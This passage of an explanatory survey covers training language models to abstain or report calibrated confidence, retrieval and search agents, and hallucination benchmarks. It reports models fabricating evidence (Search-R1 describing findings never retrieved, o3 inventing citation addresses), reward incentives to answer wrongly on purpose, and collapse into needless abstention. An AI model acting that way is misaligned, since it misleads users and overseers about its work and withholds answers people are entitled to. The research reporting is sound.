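An incentive to answer wrongly does not always reduce accuracy much. The doubled version reduced accuracy to almost zero on DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, but hardly changed it on the easier BigMath. On all four datasets, the version with equal weights kept accuracy within two percentage points of the right-answers-only model and greatly improved calibration. These tests used new questions from the same datasets as the training, so they don't show how the models would do on other subjects.

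Good average calibration also hid large errors in confidence. On BigMath, the equal-weights model had an overall calibration error of only 0.02, but it was underconfident on the easiest third of the problems (95% accuracy, 86% average confidence) and overconfident on the hardest third (31% accuracy, 50% average confidence), where a warning would be most useful.

In a few training runs, the confidence figure stopped matching the model's own explanation. One response named the production company behind an episode of *The Grand Tour*, said that a source stated the answer directly, and then gave a confidence of 10 out of 100. Tan and colleagues suspect that the model was using a scale of 0 to 10. Because the model was initially overconfident, low figures earned more reward, so training may have reinforced the misreading. The problem mostly disappeared when they repeated the runs, but it shows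 that rewarding the number alone does not keep it consistent with the explanation.

### Rewarding abstention

Training can also score a model's decision to abstain without asking it to state its confidence. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −*λ* for a wrong answer. To maximize its expected score, a model should then answer only when its chance of being right is above *λ*/(1 + *λ*).

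In a first test, the prompt included the penalty for a wrong answer. Even with a penalty of 100, most of the eleven leading models abstained on fewer than 1% of questions about mathematics, medicine and science. Kalai and colleagues found that models responded more to stated penalties on questions about obscure facts, so the type of question may matter.

Mohamadi and colleagues trained separate copies of Qwen3-1.7B with different penalties for wrong answers on logic puzzles, in which some characters always tell the truth and others always lie. With no penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of puzzles wrong. With penalties of 1, 2 or 5, wrong answers fell below 2%. These models abstained selectively, on 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones.

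The effect was weaker on difficult problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, with the larger Qwen3.5-4B:

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Accuracy on answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 89% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 93% |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.75% | 95.8% |

Training with a penalty of 1 for wrong answers removed almost half the errors and lowered the share of right answers by only about one percentage point. A penalty of 10 removed more errors but lowered that share by about 26 points. The model trained with the penalty of 10 declined 34% of the problems, and the model trained without a penalty would probably have got about three-quarters of those right. Declining them still makes sense if a mistake does ten times as much harm as a right answer does good, because answering is then worthwhile only when the chance of being right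 is above 91%.

The same trade-off appeared on medical questions, including a dataset not used in training. On MATH, the abstention-trained models also scored higher than a model trained with Damani and colleagues' method whenever mistakes carried a penalty. But each abstention-trained model suits one size of penalty, while a developer can apply any threshold to a confidence figure.

An abstention can also depend on chance. On the logic puzzles, the model trained with a penalty of 1 got 77.5% right on a single attempt and abstained on 19.5%. When Mohamadi and colleagues repeated each question up to 64 times until the model answered, it got 92.5% right and abstained on only 0.5%. Wrong answers also rose, so a user who keeps asking loses some of the protection of abstention.

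### Collapse into always abstaining

The puzzle-solving model abstained on everything when the penalty was 20. *KARL* (2026) attributes this kind of collapse to how training compares responses. Many methods sample a group of responses to the same question and reinforce those that score above the group's average.

Suppose a model early in training gives six wrong answers and two abstentions to a hard question, with each wrong answer scoring −1 and each abstention 0. Both abstentions score above the average of −0.75, so training makes abstaining more likely, even if the model could have learned to answer the question with more practice. Once all eight responses are abstentions, they all score the same and the model has nothing left to learn from. "Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient" argues that abstention can also disable a penalty commonly used to keep a model from moving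 too far from its original version. It proposes a remedy similar to Damani and colleagues' reward for right answers and accurate confidence.

A model that collapses into abstaining can sometimes recover. With a penalty of 10, Mohamadi and colleagues' model abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles after about 80 training steps, but on only 10% by step 300. Presumably it still answered enough of them correctly for training to reinforce answering.

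Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, found that models can respond differently to the same reward. On multiple-choice medical questions, a reward of 0.3 for "I don't know" made the 2-billion-parameter model Granite 3.3 abstain every time. The same reward made Qwen3-4B abstain on 41% of questions and reduced its wrong answers from 32.5% to 10.3%. On open-ended questions, the training had little effect because the models so rarely said "I don't know" that there was almost nothing to reinforce.

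Several newer methods adjust the reward for each question. *TIAR* (2026) estimates *p*, the share of the model's attempted answers that are right, and rewards abstention with 1 − 2*p*. Abstaining earns 1 point if every attempt fails and loses 1 point if every attempt succeeds. The break-even chance of being right is still 50%, as it was with a fixed reward of 0 for abstaining and a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, but the incentive is stronger on both sides of it. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains agents that search for information, also lowers the reward for abstaining when the model starts to collapse.

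### Training the model or a separate selector

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, published in October 2026, also tested whether training Qwen3-14B itself to abstain works better than the separate selector described earlier. It tested four versions of reinforcement learning, three times each. The reward was 1 minus the threshold for a right answer, minus the threshold for a wrong one, and 0 for abstaining. The table shows results averaged over thresholds of 65% and 85%, including those for the best of the four trained versions.

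| Method | TriviaQA: questions answered | Wrong among answers | Average score | NQ-Open: average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 79% | 43% | −0.141 | −0.279 |
| Best version of reinforcement learning | 28% | 22% | 0.009 | −0.023 |
| Original model with a calibrated P(True) filter | 20% | 23% | 0.024 | −0.031 |
| Separate trained selector | 31% | 14.5% | 0.042 | −0.012 |

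Reinforcement learning made the model far more cautious, but on TriviaQA it scored lower than the simple filter, which required no training of the model. The researchers also tested larger groups of responses, training at several thresholds and a reward that followed the threshold, but results varied so much between repeats that none showed a reliable benefit. Each run used only 504 questions, so longer training might do better. In an earlier experiment by the same team, training with a penalty for mistakes clearly beat training on right answers alone.

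The trained models did not learn to follow the stated threshold closely. Raising it from 65% to 85% reduced the share of TriviaQA questions answered by only 2.0 percentage points. The reduction was 2.2 points in a version whose reward ignored the threshold. Mohamadi and colleagues found a similar result when they trained one model with varying penalties in its prompts. Its abstention rate changed by 8 points across the range of penalties, compared with 34 points across models trained separately for each penalty.

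A separate selector also removes the incentive to answer wrongly on purpose, because it cannot change the answers it judges. However, it can still learn from incorrect marks. A reviewer who checked 150 responses found 40 correct ones that the automatic program had marked wrong. The researchers chose the sample to cover different kinds of cases, so this is not an overall error rate. Still, any method trained on such marks may learn to doubt correct answers that use unexpected wording.

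The selector's ranking of answers carried over to NQ-Open better than its confidence values did. Its area under the ROC curve there was 0.787, compared with 0.648 for the original P(True) scores, but it scored below a system that declined every question. Damani and colleagues' model showed the same pattern on unfamiliar datasets, where its discrimination was almost unchanged (0.68, compared with 0.69 on HotpotQA) but its calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.21. Training can therefore produce a useful signal of doubt, but developers need to recalibrate it for the questions users ask.

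## Does looking things up help a system judge its own answer?

A model that uses retrieval has to estimate both whether it has learned the answer and whether the documents it fetched settle the question. The documents may omit a fact the model has learned, or plainly state one it hasn't. Even a clear answer in a document can be wrong.

### Reading systems that could return no answer

In the first version of SQuAD, every question had an answer in its passage, so a system only had to pick the most likely phrase. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) added 53,775 questions that their passages could not answer. Each question had to be on the passage's topic, and the passage had to contain a plausible wrong answer. For example, one passage mentions a 1937 treaty on whale hunting without naming it, and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. When asked for the name of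 the treaty, a system that only picks the most likely phrase may give the name of the act.

The researchers scored systems by F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words and full credit for abstaining on an unanswerable question. The best system scored 66.3, people scored 89.5, and a system that always abstained would have scored 48.9. About half of the wrong answers to unanswerable questions exactly matched the plausible answers the writers had in mind.

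To abstain, a system needed a score for "no answer" that it could compare with the score of its best phrase. *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension* (2017) used a single learned number for every passage. *BERT* (2018) calculated a new score each time from the question and passage together. It scored each phrase by adding a score for its first word to a score for its last, and treated a marker at the start of the text as a phrase that meant "no answer". The system answered only if

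$$s_{\text{best phrase}} > s_{\text{no answer}} + \tau$$

where *τ* is a threshold chosen to give the highest F1 on a separate set of questions.

The best threshold for abstaining depends on the share of questions that have no answer. About a third of SQuAD 2.0's training questions are unanswerable, compared with half of its test questions. *U-Net* (2018) therefore raised its threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 for the test, which made the system abstain more often.

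Natural Questions, another dataset from this period, pairs real Google searches with Wikipedia pages. Annotators found no answer on 51% of the pages. Alberti, Lee and Collins (2019), in *A BERT Baseline for the Natural Questions*, cut each page into about 30 overlapping pieces and ranked candidate phrases by their score minus the "no answer" score. This difference is the log odds that the phrase is the answer rather than "no answer".

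But those odds did not match real use. About 98% of the pieces contained no answer, and the researchers kept only one in 50 of those without an answer for training. A difference of 0 therefore meant even odds in the training mix, but odds of roughly 50 to 1 against the phrase in the full set of pieces. The scores could still rank phrases, and the official scoring program set the threshold.

### Do the documents contain enough to answer?

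A language model can combine what it reads with what it remembers, so the answer does not have to appear in the documents word for word. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call the documents sufficient if they contain enough information for a plausible, definite answer. Suppose the question is which country Ali lives in. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

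Joren and colleagues count contradictory documents as insufficient unless something in them shows which one applies to the question. They allow sufficient documents to be false so that a program can judge sufficiency without knowing the right answer.

People labelled 115 difficult combinations of a question and documents. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, matched 93% of the labels. The table shows how four models from 2024 responded to the same 115 questions.

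| Model | Wrong, sufficient documents | Wrong, insufficient documents | Abstained, insufficient documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 36.5% | 53.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25.4% | 34.6% | 55.8% |

Only 52 of the questions had insufficient documents, so one answer changes those figures by about 2 points.

Giving a system insufficient documents may be worse than giving it none. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly when given no documents and 66.1% when given insufficient ones. The second figure covers only questions for which the documents were insufficient, and these were probably harder than average, which may explain part of the rise.

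Abstaining whenever the documents are insufficient would be too strict. On larger question sets, the leading models correctly answered 35–62% of the questions whose documents were insufficient. Sometimes they guessed a yes-or-no answer, and sometimes the documents contained one missing fact and the model supplied the rest from its training.

Joren and colleagues therefore fed two signals into a logistic regression, the method Watson used: the model's confidence in its own answer, and a yes-or-no label for whether the documents were sufficient. Compared with confidence alone, this raised Gemma's accuracy on the HotpotQA questions it answered by more than 10% when it answered only those it was most confident about. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, accuracy on answered questions rose by more than 5% when it answered about 70% of them. For Gemma on the harder Musique set, the regression gave the sufficiency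 label no weight and accuracy did not improve. Wagner's results also supported combining two signals, although his second signal concerned the question, not the documents.

### Training a probe to recognise unhelpful passages

As described earlier, Zhang and colleagues' hidden-state probes ranked questions better when the unanswerable training examples kept their misleading passages. Recalibration did not make up for deleting those passages. After both versions were recalibrated on the same labelled examples, the probe for Qwen2.5 7B had a Brier score of 0.088 when trained with the passages and 0.106 when trained without them. Most of the gap came from discrimination.

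A probe needs to detect when the text does not answer the question, but training it on deleted passages may instead teach it to detect missing text. The experiment cannot confirm this, because deleting a passage changes both its length and its content.

Zhang and colleagues then used the probes on 11,873 SQuAD 2.0 questions to decide whether to keep each model's answer or replace it with an abstention.

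| Policy | F1, Qwen2.5 7B | F1, Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the model's own response | 81.5 | 70.7 |
| Probe trained with passages deleted | 78.7 | 76.9 |
| Probe trained with passages kept | 82.7 | 78.9 |

The better probe clearly helped Gemma, but its gain over Qwen's own behaviour was too small to be sure of. It beat the other probe by keeping more correct answers, but accepted more answers to unanswerable questions. The advantage of keeping the passages disappeared or reversed with some other probe types and model layers.

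### When the search finds nothing useful

Search tools usually return their best matches even if none of them contains the answer. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, tested what search agents do in that situation. A search agent is a language model that can search, read the results and search again. The researchers took a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages and removed the articles that answered their 557 questions, so any right answer had to come from the model's memory.

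They tried two ways of signalling the problem. One was a standing instruction to answer "unknown" without supporting evidence. The other changed the search tool, so that it returned a message that it had found no reliable results and that the collection might not contain the information. These are the results for the 257 questions from Natural Questions:

| Agent | Abstained: normally | With instruction | With tool message | Wrong: normally | With instruction | With tool message |
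|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.2% | 19.5% | 90.7% | 79.0% | 75.5% | 7.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.6% | 24.9% | 34.2% | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.8% | 11.3% | 1.6% | 35.0% | 30.0% | 35.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.4% | 21.4% | 2.7% | 52.9% | 50.6% | 46.3% |

The wrong-answer figures are probably somewhat too high, because the scoring program looked for exact matches. Across all the agents, 65% of the wrong answers given under normal conditions copied a phrase from an irrelevant passage.

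Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, the most recent models in the test, almost always answered from memory when the search failed. Opus answered 41.6% of the questions correctly this way. The instruction made it abstain much more, but its wrong answers fell by only 2.3 percentage points while its right answers fell by 19.4. Opus was following the instruction when it withheld unsupported correct answers, but the instruction was a poor way to avoid errors because the answers Opus gave up were mostly correct.

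The tool message worked very well for Qwen, but the researchers in this test already knew which searches would fail, whereas a real tool would have to detect failures. One detector, based on the search engine's own scores, caught 16% of the failures on Natural Questions and 37% on HotpotQA, with a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5% of answerable questions. A language model judge caught 61% and 71% on the same datasets, but blocked 28% and 36% of the answerable questions. A milder signal, a low-confidence warning above the passages, had little effect, raising abstention from 15.2% to 20.6% for Qwen3-8B and from 15.6% to 17.5% for Haiku.

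A failed search can also cause a model to miss a question it would otherwise have answered correctly. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) removed the documents that supported the correct answers and let agents search as usual. Every model tested did worse than it had without search.

Agreement among web pages can be as misleading as agreement among a model's sampled answers. *EchoSpec* (2026) tested three agents with "echoes", pages that repeat a claim without being its primary evidence. The agents weighed the primary evidence well if they found it, but as the number of echoes rose from one to eight, the share of searches that reached it fell from 53–72% to 20–31%, because the echoes filled the top results and the agents stopped early. With eight echoes, agents that had not seen the primary evidence accepted the repeated claim 70–85% of the time.

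An agent's own earlier statements can also make it less likely to abstain. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), an earlier confident claim in the assistant's voice made a Gemma model abstain 31.9 percentage points less often when the evidence was neutral. For OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, the drop was 6.7 points.

### Do the cited pages support the answer?

A citation lets a user check an answer only if the page exists and supports the claim. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseComp-Plus*, found citations to pages that didn't exist and to pages that didn't support the claim while building a test for search agents. They started with the 1,266 questions of BrowseComp, an OpenAI benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web. They gave OpenAI's o3 model each question with its correct answer and asked it to search for pages that supported every clue in the question.

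The model produced no usable evidence for 124 questions. The researchers dropped another 137 because at least one of the cited pages would not download, in some cases because o3 had invented the address. Student annotators then compared the remaining 1,005 sets of pages with the clues, and spent at least 20 minutes looking for more evidence if the pages were not enough. Of these questions, 830 passed. The most common reason for failure was that the pages did not fully support the answer and the annotators could not find the missing evidence.

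So a model that has the right answer can still cite inadequate sources for it. These numbers don't measure the error rate of individual citations, because some failures had other causes and the annotators repaired some of the lists. They are also weak evidence of how often the AI search products that people use cite the wrong page.

Agents sometimes report evidence that they never retrieved. Search-R1 is an open model trained to search and rewarded for matching the right answer. When Chandradevan and colleagues' tool returned a message that it had found nothing reliable, the model searched more and then nearly always answered anyway. In 72% of its wrong answers, its reasoning described a finding that it had never retrieved.

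### Calibration over many searches

BrowseComp-Plus replaces the live web with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, so every agent searches the same material. Each agent outputs its confidence as a percentage. Chen and colleagues compared two search tools: BM25, which matches words, and Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which matches meaning.

| Model | Accuracy, word matching | Calibration error | Accuracy, meaning matching | Calibration error |
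|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 69.0% | 35.4% | 54.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3% | 29.8% | 36.8% | 24.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 22.0% | 36.1% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% | 29.3% | 33.0% | 21.6% |
| o3 | 49.3% | 12.6% | 63.5% | 16.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 13.5% | 70.1% | 9.1% |

The better search tool improved accuracy for every model in the table and calibration for all but o3. With word-matching search, GPT-4.1 and Opus 4 were about equally accurate, but GPT-4.1's calibration error was three times as large. Calibration therefore depends on both the model and the search tool.

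Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, tested whether searching itself causes overconfidence. They ran Qwen2.5-3B without a tool, with a tool but no extra training, and after reinforcement learning with the tool. For factual questions the tool was a search engine, and for mathematics it was a program that runs code. The table gives the model's average confidence on questions it got wrong in all three settings.

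| Setting | Search: Natural Questions | Search: HotpotQA | Code: AIME 2024 | Code: MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 0.879 | 0.859 | 0.968 | 0.971 |
| Tool, no extra training | 0.901 | 0.911 | 0.915 | 0.913 |
| Tool, after training | 0.948 | 0.967 | 0.868 | 0.890 |

Confidence in wrong answers rose when the model used search and fell when it used code. Xuan and colleagues suggest this is because faulty code often produces an error message, while a search nearly always returns something that looks relevant. The explanation is plausible and fits Chandradevan and colleagues' results, but the comparison between search and code used one small model and did not vary the feedback directly.

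They then trained search agents to state accurate confidence. The reward for an answer with stated confidence *q* was

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + \beta_1\bigl(1 - (1 - q)^2\bigr) & \text{if right} \\ -\beta_2\, q^2 & \text{if wrong} \end{cases}$$

Every right answer earns at least 1 and no wrong answer earns more than 0, so giving up on purpose never pays. If both weights equal *β*, the formula is the same as

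$$R = (1 + \beta)\left[y - \frac{\beta}{1 + \beta}(q - y)^2\right]$$

where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is Damani and colleagues' reward with less weight on the squared gap, multiplied by a constant. The next table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B on a checked version of SimpleQA that the training did not include.

| Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Area under ROC curve |
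|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 40.7% | 0.441 | 0.776 |
| Minus the squared gap | 24.4% | 0.050 | 0.940 |
| Minus a third of the squared gap | 40.5% | 0.177 | 0.798 |
| New reward | 40.9% | 0.150 | 0.837 |

The second row has the best calibration but by far the worst accuracy. Tan and colleagues found the same pattern when the squared gap had too much weight. The new reward cut the calibration error by two-thirds without lowering accuracy.

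The source of the documents also mattered. The 3-billion-parameter agent trained only on right answers had 34.8% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.610 when it searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. With a commercial web search service, it had 76.2% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.213. If the agent was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 96% with Wikipedia and 97% with web search, so its calibration improved because its accuracy rose while its confidence barely changed.

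An overconfident agent's stated confidence can still help rank its answers by how likely they are to be correct. In *BrowseConf*, Ou, Li and colleagues (2025) found that DeepSeek-V3.1 was right only 53% of the time on BrowseComp when it stated a confidence of 90–94%. But for both models they tested, accuracy was close to zero below 70% confidence and more than double the average above 95%. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found, with three other ways of asking for confidence, that the figures are useful for ranking but need recalibration before they are read as probabilities.

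Confidence also matters when one agent passes its findings to another. *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) trained agents to attach calibrated confidence to their reports and trained the receiving agent to take that confidence into account. Accuracy and both agents' calibration improved.

### Deciding when to search and when to stop

Searching takes time and money, so a system should search only if the expected improvement justifies them. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, so that the threshold for answering is 75% confidence. A system that is 60% confident should abstain and score 0. If a search is equally likely to raise its confidence to 95% or lower it to 25%, the system would answer at 95%, for an expected 0.8 points, and abstain at 25%. The search therefore gains 0.4 points on average. An overconfident system that starts at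 95% when its true chance of being right is 60% would estimate little benefit from searching.

Training a model to search less does not reliably make its confidence more accurate. Xuan and colleagues included in their comparison MASH, an existing method that penalizes searches during training to discourage needless ones. On Natural Questions, it lowered the calibration error of the 3-billion-parameter agent from 0.528 to 0.479, but raised that of Qwen3-4B from 0.452 to 0.543.

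Agents often stop searching too soon. *DoGBench* (2026) cites a study called SeekBench, in which search agents trained by reinforcement learning answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of cases. *DoGBench* also cites evidence that models may stop after a certain number of turns instead of checking whether they have found the decisive fact.

The usual reward probably contributes to this. According to *To Answer or to Abstain*, developers train most leading search agents with a reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 for anything else. *EchoSpec* measured the effect of such training on Qwen2.5-7B, using only answerable questions. Within 100 steps, the model's abstention rate on questions with deleted evidence fell from 47% to between 3% and 14%. Deleting the primary evidence raised abstention by only 5 to 10 percentage points in all the models in that study, so missing evidence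 had little influence on whether they answered.

An outside rule can instead determine whether a system keeps working on a question. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a Google system that keeps searching until it has sufficient context. Ou and colleagues had an agent start again, up to ten times, if its stated confidence was below a threshold chosen on separate questions. In the most accurate version, the agent also had to avoid its earlier low-confidence answers.

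| Method on BrowseComp | gpt-oss-120b: accuracy | Average attempts | DeepSeek-V3.1: accuracy | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 33.8% | 1 | 29.5% | 1 |
| Most common of ten answers | 47.5% | 10 | 36.7% | 10 |
| Try again when confidence is low | 54.5% | 3.9 | 41.8% | 5.7 |

Badly calibrated confidence can therefore still be a good guide to whether more searching is worthwhile, if the threshold is based on measured results. These agents' instructions told them to assume that every question had an answer, so low confidence did not lead them to abstain. After ten unsuccessful attempts, the system returned the answer with the highest confidence, however low that was.

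## How often do current systems answer wrongly when they should decline?

The best-known tests of this give models no search tool, so a model has to recall the answer, admit that it can't, or answer wrongly. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs one called AA-Omniscience and adds new models as they come out.

### How AA-Omniscience scores a reply

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. A program built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed the ambiguous ones. The questions were meant to cover facts that only an expert would know, such as the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. Models are told to give just the answer and that admitting ignorance is better than getting it wrong, but the prompt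 doesn't specify a penalty.

A second language model sorts the replies into four groups. For the coal coke question, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. A reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted. If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of correct, partial, incorrect and unattempted replies, then

$$\text{net score} = 100 \times \frac{c - i}{c + p + i + a}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p + i + a}$$

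When a wrong answer loses 1 point, a model needs a 50% chance of being right to break even, as Watson did. A model that declines every question scores 0.

The hallucination rate leaves out correct answers, so it is easy to misread as the share of all answers that are false. A rate of 50% means that the model gave wrong answers to half of the questions it failed to get right, and partial answers or none to the rest.

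Version 1.1, from October 2026, has 3,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the company removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, corrected faulty ones and added new ones. Most models score lower on this version, so scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

### The leaders in December 2026

In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at about 4%. Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting has the best net score (67) and accuracy (79%).

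Fable's two figures are enough to estimate its hallucination rate. Out of every 100 questions:

- It gets 79 right.
- It gets 79 − 67 = 12 wrong.
- The other 9 are partial answers or not attempted.
- Its hallucination rate is therefore 12 / (12 + 9), or about 57%.

This estimate is calculated from rounded figures, so the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%. The same calculation gives 59% and 57% for Fable's next two settings. For Claude 4.1 Opus, an older model with 36% accuracy and a net score of 4.8, it gives 49%, close to the 48% that Artificial Analysis published.

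The model with the best net score still gives a wrong answer, instead of declining, to more than half of the questions it doesn't get right. It leads because there are few such questions.

The Gemini models decline far more readily but get fewer questions right. Fable's settings have the three highest net scores, the lowest of which is 64, so a lower-ranked model with a 4% hallucination rate can have an accuracy of at most about 66%. To compare the two approaches, suppose a cautious model gets 60% right and has a hallucination rate of 4%, or 1.6 wrong answers per 100 questions. The table gives the total score per 100 questions at different penalties for wrong answers, assuming that neither model changes its behaviour.

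| Penalty for a wrong answer | Claude Fable 5.2 | Imagined cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 | 58 |
| 3 | 43 | 55 |
| 9 | −29 | 46 |

The cautious model scores higher once the penalty for a wrong answer reaches about 1.8 times the credit for a right one. At a penalty of 9, Fable would score higher by declining every question.

A low hallucination rate is not impressive by itself, because models that know little can get one by declining nearly everything. The third-lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. On an earlier leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, the equally small MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%.

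Needless refusals also lower the hallucination rate. If Fable declined 10 of the 79 questions it gets right, its rate would fall from 57% to 12/31, or 39%, with the same number of wrong answers. Its net score would drop to 57. Artificial Analysis also uses the test in its overall Intelligence Index, where accuracy is worth up to 10 points and a low hallucination rate up to 5. The extra refusals would barely change Fable's credit there, from 10.04 points to 9.96.

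### Compared with November 2025

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that, when the test came out, every model tested except Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 gave more wrong answers than right ones. A model that declined every question would have come fourth out of 36.

The table shows three models from that launch, one from an earlier 2026 leaderboard, and Fable 5.2. Most of the numbers, except for the accuracy figures, are calculated from rounded results.

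| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or not attempted | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025) | 16% | 22% | 62% | −6 | 26% |
| GPT-5, high setting (2025) | 39% | 49% | 12% | −10 | 81% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus (2025) | 36% | 31% | 33% | 5 | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December 2026, version 1.1) | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 | 57% |

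Fable gives far fewer wrong answers than Claude 4.1 Opus, but its hallucination rate is probably higher. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from knowing more, which fits Yona and colleagues' argument that models have improved more at storing facts than at recognising what they don't know. The comparison is a little unfair to Fable, because the questions it still misses are presumably harder and the newer set contains fewer easy ones.

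In 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a hallucination rate more than three times that of Claude 4.5 Haiku. A year later, two Gemini 4 models had the lowest rates of all the models tested. The two comparisons used different questions and models, but a change that large suggests that developers can greatly reduce wrong answers of this kind if they choose to.

Jackson and colleagues found that larger open models were more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. The best model depended on the subject, with Claude 4.1 Opus leading in law and software, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science.

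### Calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam

AA-Omniscience records whether a model answers but not how confident it is, while Humanity's Last Exam records both. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes how the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected the exam's 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 specialists. Reviewers considered only questions that several leading models had failed.

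Each model states a confidence with its answer, and Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* reports a root-mean-square calibration error:

$$\text{error} = \sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{\lvert B_m \rvert}{n}\, \bigl(\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2}$$

The calibration error here is the expected calibration error with each gap between confidence and accuracy squared before averaging, so large gaps count for more. In early 2025, models had accuracy below 10% and calibration errors above 80%. In April 2025, *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini* (Han, 2025) reported markedly lower calibration errors for those two models.

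Calibration errors have fallen since, but part of the fall follows automatically from higher accuracy. A model that claims 100% confidence in every answer has an error of about 100 minus its accuracy, so its error shrinks as it gets more questions right, even if it never expresses doubt. The last column of the table gives 100 minus accuracy for comparison. The names of the last four models come from the encyclopedia entry *Humanity's Last Exam*.

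| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if it always claimed 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy on the leaderboard | 54.8% | 39% | 45% |
| Second highest | 46.5% | 20% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47% | 64% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67% | 76% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was little better calibrated than a model that was certain of everything. The second model on the list had almost the same accuracy and less than half the calibration error. Its error of 20% was the lowest on the leaderboard, but still too large for users to rely on the confidence percentages it gives. There is less evidence on the newest models, since Scale Labs lists no calibration error for its latest entry, Claude Sonnet 5.5.

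### Mistakes in the answer key

If the official answer to a question is wrong, a model that gives the right answer with high confidence looks overconfident. This matters more as models improve. If 3% of a test's official answers were wrong, those errors could account for a quarter of the 12% of Fable's answers marked wrong, but only a small part of GPT-5's 49%.

*SimpleQA Verified* (2025) corrects incorrect official answers in SimpleQA, the set on which one OpenAI model gave nearly three times as many wrong answers as another of similar accuracy. The new version has 1,000 questions and better marking instructions, and models take the test without tools. Because the corrections can change scores, the results of models tested on different versions are not comparable.

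Humanity's Last Exam has had similar repairs. In September 2026, after a year of internal checks and outside feedback, the Center for AI Safety released an updated version, HLE-Rolling, which replaced some easy questions with harder ones. HLE-Diamond, a refined set, has 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. Artificial Analysis asks models for a confidence score on this set too, but its index uses only their accuracy.

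### Getting easy questions right every time

All these tests use difficult questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with easy questions, which Google DeepMind released on November 24, 2026. The test has 544 prompts in families of four closely related versions. One prompt pairs a picture of coffee mugs with the question of how many mugs at the front have no steam rising from them.

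The main measure is the share of prompt families in which a model is consistently right across repeated attempts and related versions of a prompt. The top five of the 18 models got 96–98% of prompts right on a single attempt and got every family right at least once, but they were consistently right on an average of only 85.8% of families. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best with 92.4%, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*). Among the weakest models, the gap between succeeding once and succeeding consistently was as large as 80 percentage points.

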